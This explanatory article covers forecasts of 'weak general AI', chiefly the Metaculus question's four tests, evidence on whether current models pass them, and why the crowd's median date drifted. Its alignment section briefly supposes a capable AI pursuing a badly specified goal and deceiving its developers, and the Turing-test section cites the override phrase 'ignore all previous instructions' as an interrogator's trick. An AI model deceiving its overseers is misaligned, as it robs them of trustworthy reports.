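# Forecasting weak general AI, and what its timing means for the urgency of alignment research

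## What is weak general AI, and what does a forecast of it state?

Weak general AI is a single AI system that can do several very different tasks at about the level of an educated person, without matching people at everything. The tasks in the best-known definition are holding a conversation, working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to, doing school mathematics and learning a video game. More than 1,600 people have forecast when such a system will appear, and people who worry about the safety of advanced AI often cite the result as a measure of how much time is left.

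Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence, and *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates it above the world's top scientists at that task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Weak general AI falls between narrow AI and AGI. It has some breadth but large gaps.

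*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term caught on among researchers who thought that projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field away from broadly capable machines. Some psychologists doubt that the term refers to anything. Alison Gopnik told the same magazine that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, and these can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Most definitions now in use avoid this dispute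 by listing what a system must be able to do, regardless of how it does it.

The phrase "weak AI" has an unrelated meaning in philosophy. In 1980, John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and "weak AI" for the view that a computer is a useful tool for studying minds. These views concern understanding and consciousness, so a score on a mathematics exam can't decide between them. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* explains that people conflate AGI with strong AI because they take consciousness to be either a prerequisite or a consequence of general intelligence. Some writers also use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, which is different from weak general AI.

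### The Metaculus definition

Most forecasts of weak general AI are answers to one question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter probability forecasts. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 as question 3479 and accepts dates up to 2200. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the wording in full. To qualify, a single software system must meet four criteria, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

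The system must reliably do well enough in a Turing test to earn the Loebner Prize's silver medal. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind that ended after 2019 without any program winning the silver. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an online essay that pieces the rules together from archived pages, the finals had four judges and four rounds. In each round a judge questioned one machine and one human for 25 minutes, and a machine had to fool half the judges to win the silver. The essay calls this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, so a judge who finds a weak spot can keep pressing on it. The machine must also hide some of its strengths, such as knowing the exact population of Norway, which few people could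 give. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the criterion strictly, as requiring "reasonably well informed judges" who try to expose the machine.

The system must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. In "the trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", *it* means the trophy, but *it* would mean the suitcase if "big" were "small". The question lists Winogrande, a large collection of such sentences, as a suitable test, provided that people also score at least 90% on it.

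In mathematics, the system must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, given only images of the exam pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The 2020 wording also limited the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, but later copies of the question omit this limit. The phrase "easily completable" overstates how easy this task is, since by definition three in four students who take the exam score below the 75th percentile.

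The last test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s in which an explorer climbs through underground rooms, collects keys and avoids traps. The game rarely awards points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. The system must learn to explore all 24 rooms using the screen image and the standard controls, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

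One "unified" system has to do all this. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress in words while it plays. This requirement is meant to rule out a set of specialist programs behind a shared interface, but it doesn't demand broad ability. A developer could take one large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and the Atari game. That single network would handle all the tasks and could talk about what it was doing, so it would satisfy the requirement without being much good at other tasks.

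The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when developers state confidently and credibly that a system they already have could do it. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author, listed on the site only as Anthony (2020), and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date when the system and its abilities first became public, even if the ruling comes much later, so the correct answer may be a date that has already passed.

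### Graded definitions

A pass-or-fail threshold gives forecasters an event to date, but it gives no idea how far along a system is. Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, sort systems on two scales instead. Generality has two values, narrow and general, where "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance, leaving aside a level zero for no AI, has five:

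- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill, so its English writing is measured against that of literate, fluent English speakers. To earn a level, a general system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" because the systems were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks. They listed "Competent AGI", which they consider the best match for many earlier ideas of AGI, as "not yet achieved", and their September 2025 revision still lists it that way.

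Their scheme does not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high, but probably below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the scheme makes generality all or nothing, and propose five levels of breadth instead. The objection is a good one for weak general AI, because a two-valued scale cannot describe a system that has real breadth but many gaps.

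Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measure breadth directly. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The list has ten abilities worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. A grader gives the system tasks like those in human intelligence tests and adds up the marks. For two OpenAI models they arrived at these figures:

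| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

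GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, so it could not, for example, recall the ending of a draft that a user showed it yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can therefore mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. The total also depends on the choice to average the ten scores with equal weights. If the scores were combined with a geometric mean (the tenth root of their product), a single zero would make the result zero, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero. The 57% is also dated. In August 2026, the project page still gave scores only for these two models.

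### How far apart the thresholds lie

The definitions compare the machine with different people. Metaculus uses a typical college-educated person, Morris and colleagues use adults who practise the skill in question, and Hendrycks and colleagues use an educated adult who has mastered all ten abilities, which a degree doesn't guarantee. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would report where a system falls among them on each of ten mental faculties. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by work rather than mental ability, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that an employer would have to prefer the AI to a human for almost any job to meet that standard.

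A system that barely passes the four Metaculus tests would count as weak general AI, but it could score zero for auditory processing and almost nothing for memory storage, which together make up about a fifth of the marks that Hendrycks and colleagues require. It needs no hearing because the conversation is in text, and outside the video game it doesn't have to remember anything from one session to the next. It would also fall well short of "Competent AGI", which requires matching the median practitioner at most cognitive tasks, whereas the mathematics test only requires beating three quarters of school students. Nor would passing the tests establish that anyone would hire it.

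The forecast date depends on the threshold chosen. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of October 2027 for Anthony's question and June 2033 for the site's harder question about "general AI", which requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test, expert-level programming and a robot that can assemble a model car. A headline could report either milestone as "AGI", though the medians are more than five years apart. Superintelligence is further off still on any definition. Todd uses one from the forecasting group AI Futures, which requires a system to exceed the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

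Prominent people do not always say which threshold they mean by AGI. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

### How to read a forecast

A forecast of weak general AI, which people in the field call a timeline, is a probability distribution over the dates when it might arrive. The probabilities must add up to 100%, including some for the possibility that it arrives very late or never.

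In September 2025 Metaculus showed a median of 16 April 2027 for weak general AI, with quartiles of 10 January 2026 and 19 May 2030. The median is the date by which the crowd thought the milestone as likely as not to have happened. The quartiles cut each half in two:

| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 January 2026 | 25% |
| From then to 16 April 2027 | 25% |
| From then to 19 May 2030 | 25% |
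| Later than that | 25% |

The final quarter of the probability included 2.2% for dates after 2200. The site prints the quartiles in brackets beside the median. The crowd gave even odds that the true date would fall outside these brackets, so they are much weaker than the margin of error they resemble.

The most likely date is very probably earlier than the median of April 2027. The quarter of probability just before the median covers 15 months, or about 1.6 percentage points a month, while the quarter just after it covers 37 months, or about 0.7 points a month. The mean date is later than the median. The 2.2% of probability beyond 2200 is at least 173 years from the median, which alone makes the mean at least 3.8 years later (0.022 × 173). "Expected in 2027" could refer to any of the three dates, and forecasters usually quote the median because a few very late guesses hardly affect it.

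A median can also move later without any change in the forecaster's view of the technology. Suppose 10 January 2026 passes, no system has qualified, and the forecaster learns nothing else. The forecaster then removes the 25% probability on earlier dates and scales up the remaining 75% to total 100%. The new median is the date that originally had 62.5% of the probability before it, which falls between April 2027 and May 2030.

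### Alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. That is the difficult case because, although developers can check the work of a weaker system, one that outperforms them across a broad range of tasks might pursue a badly specified goal and deceive them about it. Morris and colleagues expect most risks of this extreme kind to arise at the levels of "Exceptional AGI" and superintelligence. They think the risks below "Expert AGI" come more from how people use the systems.

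On that view, weak general AI is an early marker, and its date is alarming only if much stronger systems follow soon after. Metaculus forecasters were very unsure how soon they would. In October 2025, their median estimate of the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligence was 32.8 months, with quartiles of about 9 months and 11 years.

The argument from these forecasts for the urgency of alignment is that if broadly capable AI systems are coming within a few years, reliable methods for aligning them have to be ready by then. Nobody has such methods yet, so alignment research should have high priority now.

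## Has weak general AI already arrived?

Weak general AI has arrived in the loose sense of the term. In 2026, a single leading model can hold conversations, write software, solve research-level mathematics and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The Metaculus question sets a stricter standard, and nobody has publicly shown a system that meets it. The best current models clearly meet its mathematics criterion and probably meet the Winograd one. The other two criteria involve a Turing test with well-informed judges and the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and nobody seems to have published an attempt at either with a 2026 model.

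Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He counted three of the four criteria as met, with only the Atari game left: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. His tally is too generous about the first two, and it combines results from three different models when the question requires a single model.

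### The Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analyses 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, and then picked which one was human. Some of the models had instructions to play a particular character. The figures below are the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine. Guessing would produce 50%.

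| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine, and they mostly could. GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it competed against when it played a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Without that persona, it lost nearly two games in three.

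This is good evidence that a machine can pass a short test with ordinary judges. The Loebner silver contest differs in having 25-minute rounds and, as Metaculus's administrators read it, well-informed judges. They based this reading on old transcripts in which judges gave the chatbots Winograd schemas. The site's harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, likewise defines an adversarial test as one whose judges are told to ask "interesting and difficult questions".

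The interrogators in the 2025 experiment made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The median game ran to eight messages in just over four minutes, and a judge can learn little in that time from a teenager who answers in four words. Few interrogators wrote something bizarre to see the reaction or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Those who did had the most success, and an informed judge would start with these methods.

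It isn't certain that expertise helps, though. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier online experiment in which people who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at detecting the AI. The 2025 experiment found no consistent effect of either, but it relied on participants' own reports of how much they knew, and it didn't recruit specialists or offer a reward for being right. Jones and Bergen leave longer tests, expert judges and incentives to future work.

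A machine's chance of winning the silver depends heavily on how often informed judges can identify it. Suppose it has to fool at least two of four judges, and fools each one independently with probability 73%, GPT-4.5's overall rate. It would then win about 94% of the time. At 36%, the rate without the persona, it would win about 45% of the time. If it fooled experts in only one conversation out of ten, it would win about 5% of the time.

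Commercial models also have habits that reveal they aren't human. They show more knowledge than a person would have, give long, polite answers, and tend to lecture users who ask for something dangerous. A developer could probably train most of this out, but a model that impersonates people would earn little money. So models have met the lenient version of the criterion, but nobody has tested them against the strict version.

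### Pronouns and school mathematics

Mollick's choice of GPT-3 for the Winograd criterion looks wrong. Even GPT-4, a later model, scored 87.5% on Winogrande in OpenAI's 2023 technical report, just short of the required 90%. Models have improved enormously since then. They now routinely follow long sets of instructions and edit contracts, which involves working out what "it" refers to, so a score below 90% from a leading 2026 model would be surprising. The criterion has probably been met, but there is no recent published score on a version of the test that rules out memorised answers, which is a concern because Winogrande has been on the internet for years.

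The mathematics criterion is met. It requires a score at the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, and the same OpenAI report gave GPT-4 a score of 700 out of 800, around the 89th percentile. AGI Society notes that in September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. A model like that can reach the required SAT score from pictures of the exam pages. A model trained on much of the web has almost certainly broken the question's original limit on SAT exams in the training data, but later copies of the question omit that limit.

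### *Montezuma's Revenge*

A program that learns a game by trial and error starts by pressing buttons more or less at random, then does more of whatever earned points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random play earns almost nothing. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a first room that gives 100 points for fetching the key and 300 for opening a door with it. To reach the key, the explorer has to climb down and up ladders and get past a skull that kills on contact. A program that dies on the way scores zero, the same as one that stood still, so it gets no signal that it was getting closer.

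Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and learning programs usually choose an action every four frames. On that convention the 100 hours that the criterion allows come to 5.4 million steps. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, list scores for Rainbow, a strong trial-and-error learner:

| Steps of training | Approximate hours of play | Score |
|---|---|---|
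| 250,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 2.5 million | 46 | 50 |
| 25 million | 463 | 544 |
| Human player | | 4,753 |

An average of 50 points after 46 hours means that the program hardly ever got beyond the first key.

Researchers at Uber got around this in 2019 with Go-Explore, a program that scored far above human players. It kept an archive of the places it had reached, returned to a promising one by restoring a saved copy of the game, and explored from there. The program had no representation of what a key or a ladder is for, so it had to try a huge number of positions. That took billions of frames, and each billion is about 4,600 hours of play. Restoring a saved game is also not one of the standard controls.

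Newer methods need less training. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) presents one that rewards a program for improving its predictions of the game. It made real progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while an older method that rewards the program for finding unfamiliar screens needed 50 million. If those steps are also four frames each, that is about 370 and 930 hours of play, and the progress was still far short of 24 rooms.

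General models have an advantage here because they already know that keys open doors. When Sasso and colleagues showed GPT-4o sets of four frames and asked it what to do next, it correctly identified fetching the key as the goal, but it still scored zero because it couldn't time a jump. They call this a "knowing-doing gap" and found it in several other games. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and they gave it no chance to practise, so the result is weak evidence of what a 2026 model could learn in 100 hours.

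No one seems to have reported how a 2026 general model does on Montezuma's Revenge. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which requires an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes, was 29 April 2026. That date has passed without news of a success.

The nearest evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal from rare rewards, and plan how to reach it, which is much of what makes *Montezuma's Revenge* hard. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%. By 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets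 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures of 70.3% and 100% for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored above 98% even at medium effort, where its standard score fell to 38.6%, so memory probably limited it more than reasoning did. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it reducing each game to a compact set of logical rules and tracking the state of play in a private shorthand.

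ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test the timing of jumps, though, which is where GPT-4o failed. Evidence from faster games is limited. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's run in which the model finished a 3D puzzle game without a walkthrough, but the setup included a modified pausing tool, and the model may well have read about the game in training. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that the model got further in Minecraft than any other AI system in a 141-hour test, but turned to growing potatoes after a monster blew it up.

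A 2026 model would quite likely explore the 24 rooms if the game paused while the model chose each move, and the criterion's phrase "equivalent of" 100 hours seems to permit that. But this is a guess. Nobody has reported running the experiment, so the criterion is untested.

### One system, and an open question

The unity clause is probably met. A single leading model can now read text and images, hold a conversation and operate software, and it can explain a solution or describe its progress in a game as it works. A persona prompt shouldn't disqualify a model. Jones and Bergen argue that a developer could permanently train in the same behaviour, so it makes no real difference whether it comes from the model or its instructions.

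A harder case would be a model that wrote and trained its own small game-playing program to get through *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some forecasters would count that as one system using a tool, and others would count it as two systems. The question's author and his two experts might have to decide.

No one has put a single model through all four tests, and no developer has stated that its model would pass them. Brockman and Huang made much stronger claims in September, but neither mentioned these criteria. Metaculus still listed question 3479 as open at some point between July and October 2026, with a median of 3 September 2027 and quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. There was no known resolution as of early December.

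### The argument about the word "general"

The public argument is about AGI rather than the Metaculus criteria. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current systems are already generally intelligent. They contend that Alan Turing, who proposed his test in 1950, would have accepted today's models as intelligent. They cite a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time, along with strong results in mathematics, science, coding and creative writing. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that such systems exist "by reasonable standards", once people make fair comparisons and stop treating human intelligence as the only kind.

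They acknowledge that this is, or was, a minority view. They cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of leading researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. The objection is fair, because a system can have broad, flexible ability and still fall well short of skilled people at much cognitive work. Most people who deny that AGI has arrived mean only that current systems fall short in this way.

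In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replies that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions, so high scores don't establish general intelligence. In October 2026, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a related complaint from independent researchers and benchmark creators. They attributed GPT-6 Astra's record scores more to heavy optimisation of its prompts than to general intelligence.

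Both complaints have some force, but they don't fit ARC-AGI-3 well. The model can't have memorised games it has never seen, and the adapted setup gave it memory but no hints about the rules. Even so, as AGI Society points out, ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score on its test would not prove AGI.

Experiments can settle part of this argument, and reliability is the clearest example. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An assistant that fails more than a quarter of its computer tasks needs someone to check its work. People can measure how often it fails in ordinary use and how quickly that rate is falling.

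Learning from experience can also be tested. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook and were encouraged to take notes, but they showed almost no improvement and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can learn from experience, since a model that solves an unfamiliar game must have learned something while playing it. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Epoch AI tested older models, and applying lessons across 30 long playthroughs is a different skill from solving one short puzzle. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Earthborne Rangers would show whether it has the same weakness.

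Even if everyone agreed on the failure rates and the learning curves, they could still disagree about whether a system that can't learn on the job deserves to be called general, and no experiment would settle that. Physical skill is the clearest example. Nobody claims that a chatbot can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, one of the older proposed tests of AGI. But Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out, while the harder Metaculus question requires them, so people can agree about what the machine does and still give opposite answers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

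One way to resolve this disagreement is to fix the definition before looking at the results. Marcus, who criticized Huang for offering "no evidence and no definitions", has done this with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They list ten very different tasks, of which an AI must complete at least eight to count as strong evidence of generality. But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he also helped write the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

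## Why has the crowd's date for weak general AI moved later?

Between July 2023 and June 2026, the Metaculus crowd's median date for weak general AI moved from January 2026 to June 2028, even though AI was improving quickly. Within the next four months, it moved earlier by almost ten months. Most of the earlier delay arose because any forecast date tends to move later as time passes without the event, but the jumps along the way need other explanations.

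### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Each forecaster on Metaculus draws a probability curve over possible dates, and the site averages the curves into one. Suppose three people put the chance of weak general AI by the end of 2027 at 80%, 50% and 20%. If they counted equally, the combined curve would show a 50% chance by then, so the crowd's median date would be the end of 2027.

The crowd's date mostly reflects the most recent forecasts, because Metaculus gives newer ones more weight. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n. In early September 2025 the question had 1,675 forecasters. If all their forecasts still counted, the newest 55 had half the total weight, the newest 200 had more than 90%, and the older half had less than 0.001%.

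This weighting lets the median respond to news, but the median can also move without news if the few dozen people who happen to update are unusually optimistic or pessimistic.

A forecaster's past accuracy doesn't affect their weight in the crowd's forecast. Metaculus used to publish a second forecast that gave more weight to people with good records, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had hardly done better than the ordinary crowd, with a Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) of 0.107 against 0.108.

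### The path of the date

Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported the crowd's date as January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020, implying a 2020 date of roughly 2051. Language models explain much of the change, since they made conversation, interpreting ambiguous pronouns and school mathematics feasible in those three years. The question's title may also have contributed, because it originally referred to "artificial general intelligence" and some early forecasters may have had something harder in mind than the four tests.

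The last column below gives the wait from the day of the forecast to the median date.

| When the forecast stood | Median date | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | about 370 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 30 |
| 30 June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | 19 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 |
| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | 19 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 25 |
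| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 |
| July to October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 to 14 |

The median was once even earlier. When a market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened on the betting site Manifold, its creator quoted the Metaculus date as 18 October 2025.

### Drift

Suppose a forecaster thinks that weak general AI has the same chance of arriving in each year until it arrives, and that the median is three years away. The chance of it not arriving within three years is then one half, so the yearly chance of arrival is 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or 20.6%. In January 2025, this forecaster's median is January 2028. If weak general AI hasn't arrived by January 2026, the yearly chance is still 20.6%, so the median is still three years away, in January 2029. The median moves one day later for each day that passes without an arrival, even though the forecaster's assumptions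 haven't changed.

Real forecasters also learn from waiting. If the yearly chance of arrival is 20.6%, the chance of going ten years without one is only about one in ten. A forecaster still waiting after ten years should suspect that the true yearly chance was lower, which would move their median date later by more than a day for each day that passes.

The wait until the median date is therefore a better guide to the crowd's opinion than the date itself. From July 2023 to June 2026, 35 months passed and the median moved 29 months later. With a constant monthly chance of arrival, it would have moved the full 35 months. The wait fell from 30 months to 24, so the crowd became slightly more optimistic even though its date moved later.

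Forecasts on the site's separate question about an AI learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 30 minutes show almost pure drift. In December 2024 the median was 27 July 2025, seven months away. At the end of August 2025 it was 28 February 2026, six months away, and by November it was 29 April 2026, between five and six months away. The date moved nine months later in about eleven months, so the wait barely changed.

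Drift could explain why the median date for weak general AI moved 14 months later between June 2025 and March 2026, a period of under nine months. If the crowd had given weak general AI the same chance of arriving each month, drift would have moved the median by nine months at most. But the crowd's curve put much of its probability on near dates, so the median moved faster as those dates passed. On 30 June 2025, Metaculus showed 25% of the probability on dates up to 20 November 2025, and the next 25% was spread over another 15 months. Removing the first 25% in November would have moved the median to the 62.5% point of the original curve, probably in the first half of 2028. The actual median in March 2026 was April 2028.

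This calculation may overstate the effect of drift, because some of the first quarter may already have been on past dates in June. Still, the move is small enough that drift could explain all of it.

The crowd's median date moved later by 12 weeks in 18 days, reaching 2 May 2027 in mid-July 2025. It moved earlier by about two weeks over the summer, and then later by six months in eight weeks. Drift is too slow to explain the two jumps, and it can't move a date earlier. The July jump may have happened simply because new forecasters joined. The number of forecasters rose from 1,645 to 1,663 in those 18 days, and the 18 newcomers could have had up to a fifth of the total weight.

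### Did forecasters lose confidence in AI?

The crowd's date may have moved later in 2025 because forecasters became less optimistic about reasoning models. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on AI and other global problems, describes how excitement about these models rose and then faded. Developers had trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. Enthusiasts hoped the gains would spread to messier work, where it is hard to tell whether someone has done the right thing. As the year went on, this seemed less likely, and people lengthened their timelines.

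A loss of faith in AI progress could explain the autumn of 2025, when the wait rose from 19 months to 24, but it doesn't fit the months that followed. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median for weak general AI moved another eight months later, while the median for the harder question about general AI moved four months earlier, from June 2033 to February 2033. If forecasters had been losing faith in AI progress, they should have moved both dates later. The passage of time explains the difference better. Eight months passed without weak general AI arriving, and its median moved later by the same amount. The crowd had put little probability on general AI arriving that soon, so ruling out those months removed little from that forecast.

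### Forecasting the tests instead of the technology

Drift explains why the date moved later, but the small change in the wait is harder to explain. Three years of fast progress should have shortened the wait a lot, but it fell only from 30 months to 24.

One possible reason is that the forecasters were predicting when an AI would pass the four tests, which nobody is trying to pass. Developers have no commercial reason to train their best models for them. If the main obstacle is that nobody runs the tests, a better model hardly changes the chance that somebody will run them next year. In that case, the yearly chance and the expected wait stay roughly constant, so the forecast date moves later as time passes.

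Some people who follow the question think its specific requirements are delaying its resolution. A trader on the Manifold market bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a hobbyist's test of OpenAI's computer-using agent, says the question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020 and remains open only because of the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge.

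The contest that defines the Turing test requirement, the Loebner Prize, no longer exists. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous", the site's label for cases where nobody can establish the answer. The weak general AI question requires only a test of the same type, so it could still resolve if somebody organised one.

These few individuals don't show what most forecasters had in mind. The latest move counts against the idea that the tests alone determine the date. After 20 June 2026, the median for weak general AI moved earlier, from June 2028 to September 2027, and the median for general AI moved from February 2033 to November 2030. The tests hadn't changed, and nobody had announced an attempt at them. General AI on Metaculus also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so a new opinion about Atari games can't explain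 why both dates moved. Most likely, forecasters saw better models and updated. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is an obvious candidate, but ARC Prize published it on 3 September, and the medians may have moved before then.

So the strict criteria probably slowed the crowd's response to progress without preventing it.

### What the crowd's date can and cannot tell

The median is a reasonable record of how a group of interested volunteers reacts to AI news. It is most useful for comparisons, such as whether the wait is getting shorter or whether the dates for two milestones are moving together. It is a poor basis for planning to the nearest year, since it moved by almost ten months in four months or less.

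Forecasters also have very little reason to work hard on this question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. Question 3479 opened in January 2020 and closes in January 2200. If it resolves in September 2027, about 7.6 of the 180 years, or 4%, will count. The best possible score on a question of this kind is 183 points, so a perfect forecast made on the first day and kept would earn fewer than 8, and one made in September 2025 would earn about 2. The median score on such questions is 14. Forecasters still get their best expected score by entering what they really believe, but they can gain far more points by spending a weekend on a question about next month's inflation figure than on this one.

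Forecasters also cannot show how sure they are by staking more on a question they understand well. *Metaculus and medians*, an essay on the site's methods, relays the complaint that a stranger's bluff counts as much as an expert's forecast. A forecaster can express confidence by drawing a narrower curve, but that curve gets no extra weight.

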